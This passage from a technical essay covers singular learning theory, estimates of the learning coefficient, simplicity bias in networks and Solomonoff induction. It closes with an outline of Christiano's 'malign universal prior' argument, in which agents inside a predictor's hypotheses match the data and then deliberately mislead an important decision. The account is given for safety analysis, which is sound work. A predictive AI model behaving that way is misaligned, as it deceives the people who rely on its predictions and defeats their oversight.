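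Skalse's example was a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials up to the fourth degree. Each of the five coefficients is a product of a different number of parameters, from one to five. He argued that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than simpler functions that fit the same data, because the parameters can change in more directions without changing the function.

Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower learning coefficient, and a calculation shows that the two are equal. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each of its coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, however many parameters it contains and whether or not its true value is zero. Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2, and only the multiplicity m differs. If the constant term is the product of five parameters and the coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, then m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for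 the constant function 1. This favours x⁴ by 4 ln ln n, or about 10.5 nats after a million observations. The example supports Skalse's point, but only through the smaller ln ln n correction. The lookup-table model, which Lau and colleagues later published partly in response to Skalse, illustrates his point with λ itself.

Murfet accepted the general argument. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all. He agreed that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and that some introductions to the theory had given readers the wrong impression. But he argued that the theory reduces that question to why networks have a low attainable loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation (a second quantity in Watanabe's formulas for the error). Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial,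 but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would lead to an answer sooner.

Other replies defended a link between λ and simplicity in networks. Carroll, who had written one of the introductions that Skalse criticized, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and K to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Another participant supported this by arguing that data from smaller networks have lower learning coefficients. If a network with three hidden units generated the data and the learner has four, for example, the spare unit leaves some weights free, which lowers λ. Skalse answered that this argument helps only if small networks describe the world well, which is an assumption about the world and not a result of the theory. He said that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but objected that the correlation needs its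 own explanation.

Foré argued in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that Skalse's own explanation, based on the parameter-function map, also counts as learning theory for singular models, and that nothing prevents researchers from relating it to λ.

### Limits on how far an architecture can distort simplicity

One comment under Skalse's post sketched an argument that restores part of the invariance theorem. Anyone who has a description of the architecture can specify a function by naming the region of weights that computes it, and a larger region takes fewer bits to name. Up to a constant factor, this gives

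share of weight settings that compute f ≤ 2^(K(architecture) − K(f))

For example, if an architecture takes 1,000 bits to describe and a function takes 10,000, at most about 2^(−9,000) of the weight settings produce the function. The lookup table can take up so much of the interval in the constructed model only because the model's formula already contains the table. In Solomonoff's theory, the machine that prints the table after reading a single 1 also has the table built in.

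This inequality limits the share of complex functions, but it allows simple functions to have a small share too. Polynomials also have a short description, yet they often generalize badly. The commenter concluded that networks must have fewer simple functions with a very small share than such models do. Experiments could test this, as could proofs like Bushnaq's attempt to show that networks give short programs enough weight.

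The inequality also concerns volumes, whereas λ is an exponent that determines the volume only when ε is very small. Skalse objected to the theory's reliance on unlimited data, since the puzzle of generalization is about limited data. Murfet replied that we can find out how much data the formulas need only by experiment, and that the formulas had worked surprisingly well on small samples in a toy model. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that for models with many parameters the errors in the formula can be very large at finite sample sizes, and that the exact result holds only if the degeneracy is exact.

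λ depends on the exact form of the model, so a small change to the lookup-table model can alter it greatly. If we replace w⁸ by w⁸ + 0.001w in both places, λ for the table rises from 1/16 to 1/2, the same value as for the identity. Yet at an excess loss of one millionth, the good region near the table shrinks only from 42 to 40 percent of the interval. At 10⁻¹², it shrinks from 18 to 0.1 percent, but a learner needs about a trillion observations to reach that precision. With a million observations, the learner would behave almost as if λ were still 1/16.

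## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

No algorithm computes K, but λ is easier to estimate because it describes how the loss rises around a solution, and a computer can sample nearby points. Researchers have estimated λ this way for networks with billions of parameters. However, the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and in large networks they reflect the loss at a much coarser precision than the definition of λ requires.

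### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues start with a trained network, whose parameters are w*, and a training set of n examples. They sample other parameters w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) × |w − w*|²)

Here Lₙ(w) is the average training loss, β weakens the influence of the data, and γ ties the samples to the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*))

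with β = 1/ln n. For a million examples, the factor n/ln n is about 72,400. If the sampled networks have an average loss 0.001 nats above that of the trained network, λ̂ is about 72.

The volume law explains why this works. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below s is proportional to s^λ, then the density of parameters at excess loss s is proportional to s^(λ−1). The sampler multiplies this density by exp(−nβs). The sampled excess loss then has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying its average by nβ gives λ.

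The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It repeats four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples.
2. Move a little way downhill, with an extra pull back towards w*.
3. Add random noise to every parameter.
4. Record the loss.

After discarding the early steps, one averages the recorded losses. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

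Poor sampler settings can spoil the estimate. If the steps are too large, the sampler may diverge or leave the intended region. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes runs that dropped into a different solution with a lower loss. Smaller steps help, but the sampler then needs more of them, and stopping too early makes the estimate too low. A strong pull towards w* also lowers the estimate, but if the pull is too weak, the sampler can leave the region. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that λ̂ can be negative if training stopped before reaching a minimum, because the sampler can then find many parameters with a lower loss than w*.

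### Checks against known answers

Researchers can test estimates of the learning coefficient λ on deep linear networks because Aoyagi's formula gives its value for them. Lau and colleagues estimated λ for such networks with up to 100 million parameters and got values close to the formula's. Starting from parameters found by gradient descent worked about as well as starting from an exact minimum. Furman and Lau found that the batch-based sampler agreed with a slower standard one for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

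Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found a weakness in the test on linear networks. Lau and colleagues had generated their parameters at random and taken their reference values from Aoyagi's formula, which gives the smallest λ of any optimal parameter. The λ at a random optimal parameter can be higher, so these values were only lower bounds. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed parameters whose own λ they could calculate exactly and used them to test five samplers.

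All five samplers seemed able to give unbiased estimates at some step size, but a significant fraction of the basic sampler's runs diverged at the step sizes that suited it. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks in the right order. The basic sampler underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate parameters and was accurate at more typical ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical parameters. Errors that vary with degeneracy are a problem because λ̂ is mainly used to compare solutions with different amounts of degeneracy.

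No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge. The existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient exceeds that limit when N is greater than 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the samplers' success near a single solution as an open theoretical problem.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports two further checks. The first used linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of r units, for which theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², 11 to 13 percent below the theoretical value.

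The second check used polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. A polynomial model is regular, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials can agree on a limited interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical. A likelier reason is that the high powers hardly affect the loss. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the average squared error by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too little to affect the sampling noticeably. There were also only 500 data points, which can't determine 1,001 coefficients.

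The true learning coefficient of most networks is unknown, so researchers can only check whether the estimate λ̂ changes in a sensible way. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs in ten categories. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered λ̂ and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so comparing training losses would not have shown this difference.

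### A code based on volume

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) relates λ to data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender wants to transmit n observations. In a two-part code, the sender first specifies a probability distribution and then sends the data in a code suited to it. The excess length is how many more bits this takes than a code based on the true distribution.

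The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can express is within a divergence ε of one on the list. They give shorter names to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. The length of a name is the logarithm of a ratio, the total volume of the parameter space divided by the volume of parameters whose distributions are within ε of the named one.

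A finer list fits the data better but needs longer names. Each halving of ε adds about λ bits to the name, while a poor fit costs up to about nε nats on the data. The sum λ ln(1/ε) + nε is smallest when ε = λ/n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the excess length in nats is

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

The theorem assumes independent observations with finitely many possible values, a true distribution that the network can express, and a fixed minimum probability for every value. The receiver already has the architecture, so the code, unlike the bound on −ln M, doesn't have to include a program for it.

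A rougher argument applies this to rounding. If someone stores each of a network's d weights on an evenly spaced grid, one grid cell should have no more volume than the region with excess loss below ε. This gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

The argument compares only volumes, but a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the good region if that region is narrow in some directions.

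### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They used copies from training steps 2,000 to 90,000 of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each copy, they estimated λ and measured how far they could compress the model before its loss rose by 0.5 nats.

| Method | Measure | Relation to λ̂ |
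|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights, with the range chosen to minimize the loss | Fewest levels per weight | Rises linearly over much of training |
| Rounding the weights, with the range set by the largest weight | Fewest levels per weight | Rises, with poorer linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices by products of smaller ones | Smallest fraction of parameters kept | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
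| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Most noise tolerated | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Adding equal noise to every weight | Most noise tolerated | No simple pattern |
| Removing random attention heads and retraining | Loss for each fraction of heads kept | Curves too jagged to compare |

For the first method, a straight line accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98), but the fits leave out the saved copies that did not follow the line. Urdshals and colleagues also excluded everything after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable. They suspect that changes in the size of the weights during training explain the odd results for equal noise.

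These correlations are weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Both λ̂ and the number of levels rise during training, and plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training would be correlated. A stronger test would compare models with the same loss and amount of training but different λ̂.

The sizes don't match either. The estimates are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5 nats, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so by the formula a few hundred bits should be enough to store the whole model, while even one bit per weight takes billions. The experiments therefore support using λ̂ to compare how compressible a model is at different points in its training, but they don't support the formula for the number of bits.

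### From memorized sums to a general rule

If λ̂ measures complexity, it should fall when a network replaces memorized answers with a general rule. This can be tested on modular addition, where the network adds two numbers below p and gives the remainder after division by p. Networks trained on this task often fit all the training examples early but learn to generalize only much later and quite suddenly, which researchers call grokking.

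In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with p = 53 and one hidden layer of 1,024 units from 100 random starts. They calculated λ̂ from the training data alone. On average, it peaked after the networks had memorized the training sums, then fell as accuracy on new sums increased, and kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. The total curvature of the loss, a more traditional measure of complexity, also peaked before the networks generalized, but it started to rise again afterwards.

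Their exact formulas don't explain this fall, so the evidence for it comes from the estimates. For p = 53 and 1,024 units, λ for the memorizing solution lies between 2,782.5 and 27,136. The formula for a typical general solution gives 80,896, which is almost half the number of parameters and far above the memorizing range. Cullen and colleagues note that λ is lower if the solution uses fewer distinct units, but to get below 27,136, a network could use at most 343 of its 1,024 units. The formulas also hold the hidden weights fixed in the memorizing case and let them vary in the general one, while the estimator lets all the weights vary in both.

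Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 percent of the sums in the same task, and 168 of them learned to generalize. Lakkapragada tested whether the time they took to generalize depended on the change in free energy, calculated from the loss and λ̂. The relation was in the predicted direction but weak. In a separate test on sine waves, a wide network that memorized its data had a lower λ̂ than a simple model that generalized. A lower λ̂ can therefore accompany generalization within one architecture, but it does not always show which of two different models generalizes better.

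Modular addition also shows how differently λ and K can grow. Lakkapragada cites an experiment by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob in which λ̂ grew linearly with p in networks that generalized, and Cullen and colleagues found the same. A program for the task needs little more than the value of p, so doubling p makes it only about one bit longer. The networks have separate input and output weights for every number, so doubling p roughly doubles λ̂.

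### Stages of training and the complexity of policies

In many other experiments λ̂ rises as a network learns. It rose smoothly during training in all but the smallest Pythia models. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked it in small transformers and used it to detect when the models began to learn from examples in their input. This rise fits the free energy formula, because with more data a lower loss can outweigh the greater complexity of a solution. In modular addition the training loss was already close to zero, so a more complex solution could hardly lower it, and λ̂ could fall.

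*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from prediction to action. AIXI chooses actions as well as predicting, so a successor to its measure of simplicity should cover policies too. A policy's regret is the best attainable expected reward minus the policy's own expected reward. The paper defines λ as before, but with regret in place of loss, so λ describes how the volume of parameters with nearly optimal regret shrinks as the threshold for near-optimality tightens.

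They give a policy with parameters w a weight proportional to its prior density times exp(−n Gₙ(w)), where Gₙ(w) estimates its regret from n recorded episodes. If another policy produced an episode, they adjust for how likely each policy was to produce it. They prove that the free energy near an optimal policy is n times the estimated regret plus λ ln n, up to smaller terms. The proof requires that no episode can do better than the best expected result from the same starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment that has an optimal policy within the model, but elsewhere a lucky episode can exceed that expected result.

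In Elliott and colleagues' experiment, a simulated mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid to find a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. Training usually went through three phases, and the researchers estimated λ in each phase for 25 networks.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
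| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition while λ̂ rose. In the second half of the third phase, λ̂ fell gradually even though the policy hardly changed, so λ̂ also reflects how the network implements a policy.

The means for the second and third phases differ by 202.5, which gives a rough idea of how long a simpler policy could persist. If the third policy's regret were 0.01 lower per episode than the second's, a learner that follows the formula would still prefer the second policy for about the first 250,000 episodes. However, the networks were trained by gradient steps, and Elliott and colleagues say that the relation between such training and their formula remains to be worked out.

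This λ measures the complexity of a policy, while AIXI's prior measures the complexity of an environment. A bad prior could still mislead an agent, since recorded episodes can reveal a policy's regret only if the agent sometimes takes the actions the policy would take.

### Precision

The learning coefficient λ is defined in the limit where the excess loss goes to zero, but a sampler always works at some nonzero excess loss. The difference can be described with a rate–distortion curve, which information theory uses to show how many bits a description needs for each level of permitted error. For a network, we can plot −log₂ V(ε), the number of bits needed to specify parameters with excess loss below ε, against log₂(1/ε). The slope of this curve is the number of extra bits needed to halve ε. This slope approaches λ as ε goes to zero, but it can be very different at larger ε.

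Suppose a language model has learned a general rule and 1,000 exceptions. Each exception comes up once in a million words, and getting it wrong adds 5 nats to the loss on that word. Forgetting all the exceptions raises the average loss by only 0.005 nats. At a tolerance of 0.05 nats, the weights that store them can therefore vary freely, and the slope reflects only the rule. At a tolerance of a millionth of a nat, the model can forget almost none of the exceptions, so those weights also add to the slope. A network that looks simple at a large tolerance can therefore look complex at a smaller one.

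The factor nβ sets the precision of an estimate, because the sampled networks have an average excess loss of λ̂/(nβ). For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 because the value that theory recommends made the sampling unstable. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss is 3.3 nats per token (a word or part of a word) higher than the trained model's. That is more than six times the increase they allowed in the compression experiments.

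The pull towards w* matters as well. Suppose that the loss rises as ½hw² in some direction, where w is the distance from the minimum. This direction should add ½ to λ, but a sampler that follows its target distribution exactly gives

½ × nβh/(nβh + γ)

The table compares the Pythia settings (nβ = 30, γ = 300) with the nβ recommended for a million examples, keeping γ the same.

| Curvature h | Contribution with nβ = 30 | Contribution with nβ = 72,400 |
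|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.35 |

With the Pythia settings, only directions in which the loss rises steeply count fully toward the estimate. This may partly explain why models with billions of parameters have estimates in the hundreds.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if two data distributions give nearly the same gradients in some region of parameter space, samplers that use the same random noise follow nearly the same path on both, so sampling barely distinguishes the two distributions. Urdshals and colleagues take this to mean that β sets the resolution, though they add that nobody fully understands its effect. They therefore keep the settings fixed and compare estimates only within the training of a single model, assuming the distortion stays about the same.

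An estimate of λ therefore measures effective complexity near one solution, on the training distribution and at the precision set by nβ and γ.

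## Whether random and trained networks favour simple functions

An estimate of λ describes the region around one trained solution. To apply conclusions about the universal prior to neural networks in general, we also need to know whether random weights favour functions with short programs, and whether gradient descent selects functions roughly as Bayesian updating does. Researchers study the first question by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears. They study the second by comparing trained networks with samples from a Bayesian posterior.

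### Counting the functions of random networks

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. With seven bits there are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. A network's prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network computes the function f when its weights are random.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, estimated P(f) for seven-bit functions by drawing the weights of ten-layer networks 100 million times. The results roughly fit an upper bound of the form

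P(f) ≤ 2^(b − a × complexity of f)

where a and b do not depend on f. The universal prior satisfies such a bound with a = 1 and K as the complexity.

Mingard used Lempel–Ziv complexity as a computable substitute for K. It is low when the list of a function's 128 outputs contains many repeated pieces. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that such measures are weak evidence about K. A compressor that looks for repetition finds statistical regularities, but a list with little repetition can still be produced by a very short program. As a stronger test, they suggest comparing sequences that compress equally well but come from programs of different lengths.

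Parity shows how far a substitute can differ from K. A one-line program can check whether an odd number of input bits are 1, so parity is among the simplest functions by program length. Mingard also studied a small network with weights of −1, 0 or 1. For this network, a function's complexity is defined exactly as the length of its shortest logical formula, written as clauses joined by "or". This length equals the smallest number of nonzero weights that the network's first layer needs to compute the function. No seven-bit function is more complex by this measure than parity, which takes 64 clauses of seven terms each, or 448 terms.

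With four input bits, 100 million draws of this small network produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Constant functions came up most often. Parity functions came up much less often than other functions with formulas of the same length, which is consistent with an upper bound on P(f).

### How large initial weights weaken the bias

The number of functions with complexity c grows roughly like 2^c. If a = 1, this growth cancels the fall in each function's probability, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If a = 0.9, the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as probable as those of complexity 20.

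In networks of tanh units, Mingard could lower *a* by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were almost equally probable. When the standard deviation was raised to 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the far greater number of complex functions.

Mingard then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs, so a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The networks with small initial weights made clearly fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

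This is good evidence that the prior over functions affects generalization, because both kinds of network have the same architecture and can express the same functions. The size of the initial weights might also change how training proceeds, but a Bayesian calculation based on the prior predicted the complexity of the learned functions well. Larger initial weights also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, kept almost the same bias at every size of initial weights.

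### A power law that networks share with the universal prior

Mingard also replaced the bit strings with images. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to give 20 images one of two labels each. When Mingard ranked these labellings by their probability under random weights, the probability was roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. The pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The universal prior has nearly the same pattern, because about 2^c strings have complexity c and each has probability about 2^(−c), so rank times probability changes only slowly.

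If the probability falls more slowly, like 1/rank^α with α below 1, a Bayesian learner keeps making errors even under ideal conditions. Suppose the learner's prior ranks functions by their similarity to the truth, and the learner sees the labels for half of a very large set of inputs. For α = ½, Mingard's formula gives an error rate of 29 percent on the other half. Deep tanh networks with large initial weights have an α below 1, as do perceptrons, which have a single layer of weights, on Boolean inputs.

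However, two priors can both follow Zipf's law yet favour quite different functions. For example, convolutional and fully connected networks ranked the same labellings in different orders. Mingard also derives the law for a prior that treats all pairs of images as equally similar, and so contains no information about the images. So the law alone is not evidence that networks favour functions with short programs.

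### Trained networks and Bayesian samples

In 2021 Mingard, Joar Skalse and two colleagues compared gradient descent with Bayesian sampling. They trained networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits in two classes, starting from new random weights each time, and recorded each network's labels for 100 test images. They also drew samples from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which has a convenient mathematical form. About 100,000 samples of each kind were enough to estimate the two distributions well.

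One labelling, with a single mistake, made up about half of each distribution. The average error rates were 1.88 and 1.61 percent, and labellings that were common in one distribution were usually common in the other. But gradient descent tended to produce the most probable labellings even more often than their posterior probabilities would predict, and the optimizer and batch size also changed the frequencies.

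In later experiments, Mingard found cases where trained networks and Bayesian samples behave differently. On small photographs, a convolutional network and its Bayesian counterpart had average error rates within 1.4 percentage points of each other, but they made different mistakes. The Bayesian samples misclassified two of the images about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the trained networks. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden layers respond to. The infinitely wide network used for comparison keeps its initial features.

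Trained networks may also differ from Bayesian samples for reasons other than feature learning. For tanh networks with large initial weights, single Bayesian samples misclassified 41 percent of handwritten digits, while trained networks misclassified about 10 percent. A majority vote among the Bayesian samples would also have misclassified about 10 percent. Gradient descent had come close to the posterior's average prediction rather than to a random draw from it.

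### Parity as a hard case

Dmitry Vaintrob had already used parity to argue that gradient descent is not Bayesian. Suppose an input has 50 bits and its label is the parity of 10 of them. There are about 10 billion ways to choose the 10 bits. A Bayesian learner that starts by giving each choice equal weight can almost always find the right one from 40 random examples, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices.

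This is much harder for gradient descent. In the comments under *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 post by the researcher Zach Furman, one reader said that a simple network needs on the order of n^k computation to learn the parity of k bits out of n, or about 10¹⁷ in the example. The gradient's information about a combination of k bits shrinks exponentially with k, so it gives almost no guidance until training has found most of the right bits. The same reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to report the parity of k simple image classifications. It stopped learning at around k = 4, but could reach k = 20 when each classification had its own training target.

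Furman gave an even more extreme example, the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. A large enough network can encode such a function in its weights, so a Bayesian learner would give the function some prior probability and could find it from examples. Gradient descent would break the cryptography if it could find the function in a reasonable time.

But a Bayesian learner finds parity only if its prior gives parity enough weight. Mingard trained the small network with weights of −1, 0 or 1, using a gradient-free sampling method that approximates the posterior. It eventually learned the parity of up to four of seven bits. For six or seven bits it never did better than chance, even when trained on 96 of the 128 inputs. The sampler couldn't find these functions because too few weight settings compute them.

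For seven bits, more data made the predictions worse. This is probably because changing any single bit reverses the parity, so the inputs most similar to a test input all have the opposite label.

Penalizing nonzero weights helped with the smaller parities. In this network the penalty multiplies each function's posterior weight by a factor that falls exponentially with the length of its formula. This strengthens the preference for short formulas, so it does not help with six- and seven-bit parity, whose formulas are very long. A prior that favours short formulas can therefore be strongly biased against a function with a very short program.

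### Furman's program synthesis hypothesis

Furman proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, and does this far more efficiently than any known approximation to Solomonoff induction. He uses "program" to mean a computation built from simple steps that each use only a few inputs.

His most direct evidence comes from researchers who have worked out what trained networks compute. A small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 places the numbers on a circle and adds them as angles. This method appears in the weights at about the time the network begins to answer new sums correctly. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a unit that responds to dog heads takes its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Other units reuse the same simple parts.

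Furman also offers some indirect evidence. The same network can learn real image labels and generalize, or memorize random labels and fail to generalize. He argues that this is because only the real labels can be computed by a short program. Networks with different architectures also tend to learn similar internal representations, as one would expect if they were finding the same few good programs.

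The worked-out cases show that networks can learn algorithms, but not that they usually do. Furman says that such complete results are very rare, and that in the modular addition case a penalty on large weights drove the change from memorizing to calculating. The contrast between real and random labels fits a preference for short programs, short formulas or repetitive outputs equally well.

Furman describes two gaps in the theory. The first is how to define a program in a network. One can smoothly change the weights of a network that runs one program until it runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes. He suspects that degeneracy is part of the answer, since a network with units that never respond behaves like a smaller network. The second gap is how gradient descent, which uses only information about nearby weights, could find good programs when even the fastest versions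 of Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

In the comments, one reader argued that the hypothesis should be about simple functions instead of short programs, because all networks of one architecture have equally long descriptions and how well a network generalizes depends only on the function it computes. Furman answered that gradient descent acts on the implementation of a function. Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training, so he wants to keep the "effective program" as a level of description between the weights and the function.

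The same reader doubted that simplicity is the only bias involved, because the choice of architecture still affects generalization. A reader with a doctorate in program synthesis found the term "program synthesis" misleading, since it already refers to a set of practical techniques for generating code. Another reader pointed out that improving the results has so far taken exponentially more computing power.

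Furman agreed with Mingard's group that random weights strongly favour simple functions, though he had doubts about their interpretation of the theory. He thought a purely Bayesian account had a good chance of being about 80 percent of the explanation. The rest would have to account for cases like pseudorandom functions, where the results of gradient descent differ from the posterior.

### Training networks on the output of random programs

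Choosing suitable training data can also teach a network to predict as Solomonoff's theory prescribes. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on their length, running time and output, so the resulting data follows a computable version of M. They trained transformers and recurrent networks to predict this data one symbol at a time. They prove that training on enough of it leads to the corresponding predictor, if the network can represent that predictor and training can find it.

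Larger networks predicted better, and transformers trained on this data could apply what they had learned to other tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) continues this approach with a different way of generating random data, and tests a transformer on six simple datasets it had not seen. These experiments show that networks can learn general methods of prediction. Because the preference for short programs comes from the data here, the experiments don't show that random weights favour such programs.

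A network trained in this way is also only approximately right, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) works out how large its total error can be in a particular environment μ. Let η be the network's excess log loss, averaged over the universal mixture. The total error in μ is finite, but for infinitely many environments it is of order η × 2^K(μ), while Solomonoff's bound is proportional to K(μ). The exponential appears because an environment with complexity K(μ) makes up only about one part in 2^K(μ) of the mixture, so a network can predict it very badly with almost no effect on the average loss. With η = 0.001, the formula gives about 0.03 for an environment of 5 bits and about 1,000 for one of 20 bits.

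### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025) claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff distribution, even though these models learn from human text rather than the output of random programs. They argue this by turning the model into a family of programs.

1. Use the model to compress a text x. The better the model predicts x, the shorter the compressed version.
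2. Write a program that contains the compressed text, the number of steps needed to unpack it, and a random seed. It restores x and then lets the model continue the text.
3. Add up 2^(−length) over all seeds. The total is at most M(x), since these are only some of the programs whose output begins with x.
4. Train the model further. As its loss falls, the compressed text gets shorter and the total rises towards M(x).

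Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but point out that a rising lower bound need not come close to M(x). A later version of Wan and Mei's argument assumes that the bound is close to M(x). The same construction would work for a predictor that only counts how often each letter occurs, because M dominates every computable predictor. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine, so their programs don't have to include the weights. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this can hide a constant of up to 16 billion bits.

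Zenil and colleagues argue that the training objective does not imply Solomonoff induction. A model with no limits on what it can represent minimizes its expected loss by reproducing the distribution of its training data, and program length plays no part in this. They accept that a trained network might still implement something like Solomonoff induction. Their argument is also compatible with Bushnaq's sketch, in which the preference for short programs comes from the weights and affects how a network generalizes from limited data.

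They also tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with a mixture that includes 177,591 simple programs, weighted by length, and with a code that predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. This code has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture, so by dominance the mixture's loss never exceeds the code's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

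No language model stayed within this limit. On its worst sequence of 24 digits, the best model's loss exceeded the code's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128. The worst model therefore did far worse than guessing uniformly among the three digits, which gives a loss of only 38 bits on the whole sequence.

The limit of 3.32 bits depends on the weight of 0.1, and a different universal mixture could give the code a much smaller weight. On sequences of up to 256 digits, the excess loss of the three models nearest the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits. A mixture that gives the code a weight between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻¹³ would behave the same way. For three other models the excess kept growing, which is stronger evidence against a fixed bound.

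In a separate test, Zenil and colleagues found that no mixture of the 177,591 programs matched the models' predictions, because the models gave some probability to continuations that none of these programs produces. The Solomonoff distribution would fail this test too, since it also includes every other program.

The way they read the models' predictions may also have affected the results. They kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to add up to one, which discarded up to 83 percent of one model's probability. The three models whose excess loss levelled off also gave the most probability to other symbols.

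## The argument that the universal prior is malign

Even a learner that followed the universal prior exactly might be unsafe to rely on. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that many of the programs that predict well under this prior contain intelligent agents, who could mislead anyone using the prior to make an important decision. A hypothesis is malign if it predicts well because it contains an agent, which may later make wrong predictions on purpose to gain influence. *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), an index page on LessWrong, lists ten later posts that develop or dispute the argument.

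### How the argument works

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where the problem could arise. A person in a sealed room will think about a question for a year and then write down an answer. Other people don't want to wait, so they feed sensor data to a predictor based on the universal prior, use it to predict the answer, and act on the prediction long before they can check it.

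Christiano's argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains in detail, has six steps.

1. The most direct program for the data simulates our universe and reads out the signal from one sensor. Our laws of physics may be simple, but singling out one sensor in the whole universe takes many bits.
2. Other short programs simulate entirely different universes. The universal prior doesn't penalize long running times, so these universes can be very large and old.
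3. In some of them, agents with goals evolve and gradually gain control of most of their surroundings.
4. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe contributes to the universal prior, through programs that simulate it and read out bits from some easily described place.
5. They work out where someone in another universe is using the universal prior for an important decision. They then write a copy of that person's data in the places that are easiest to describe, so a program that reads from one of these places predicts all the data correctly.
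6. When they reach the prediction that matters, they write whatever serves their goals.

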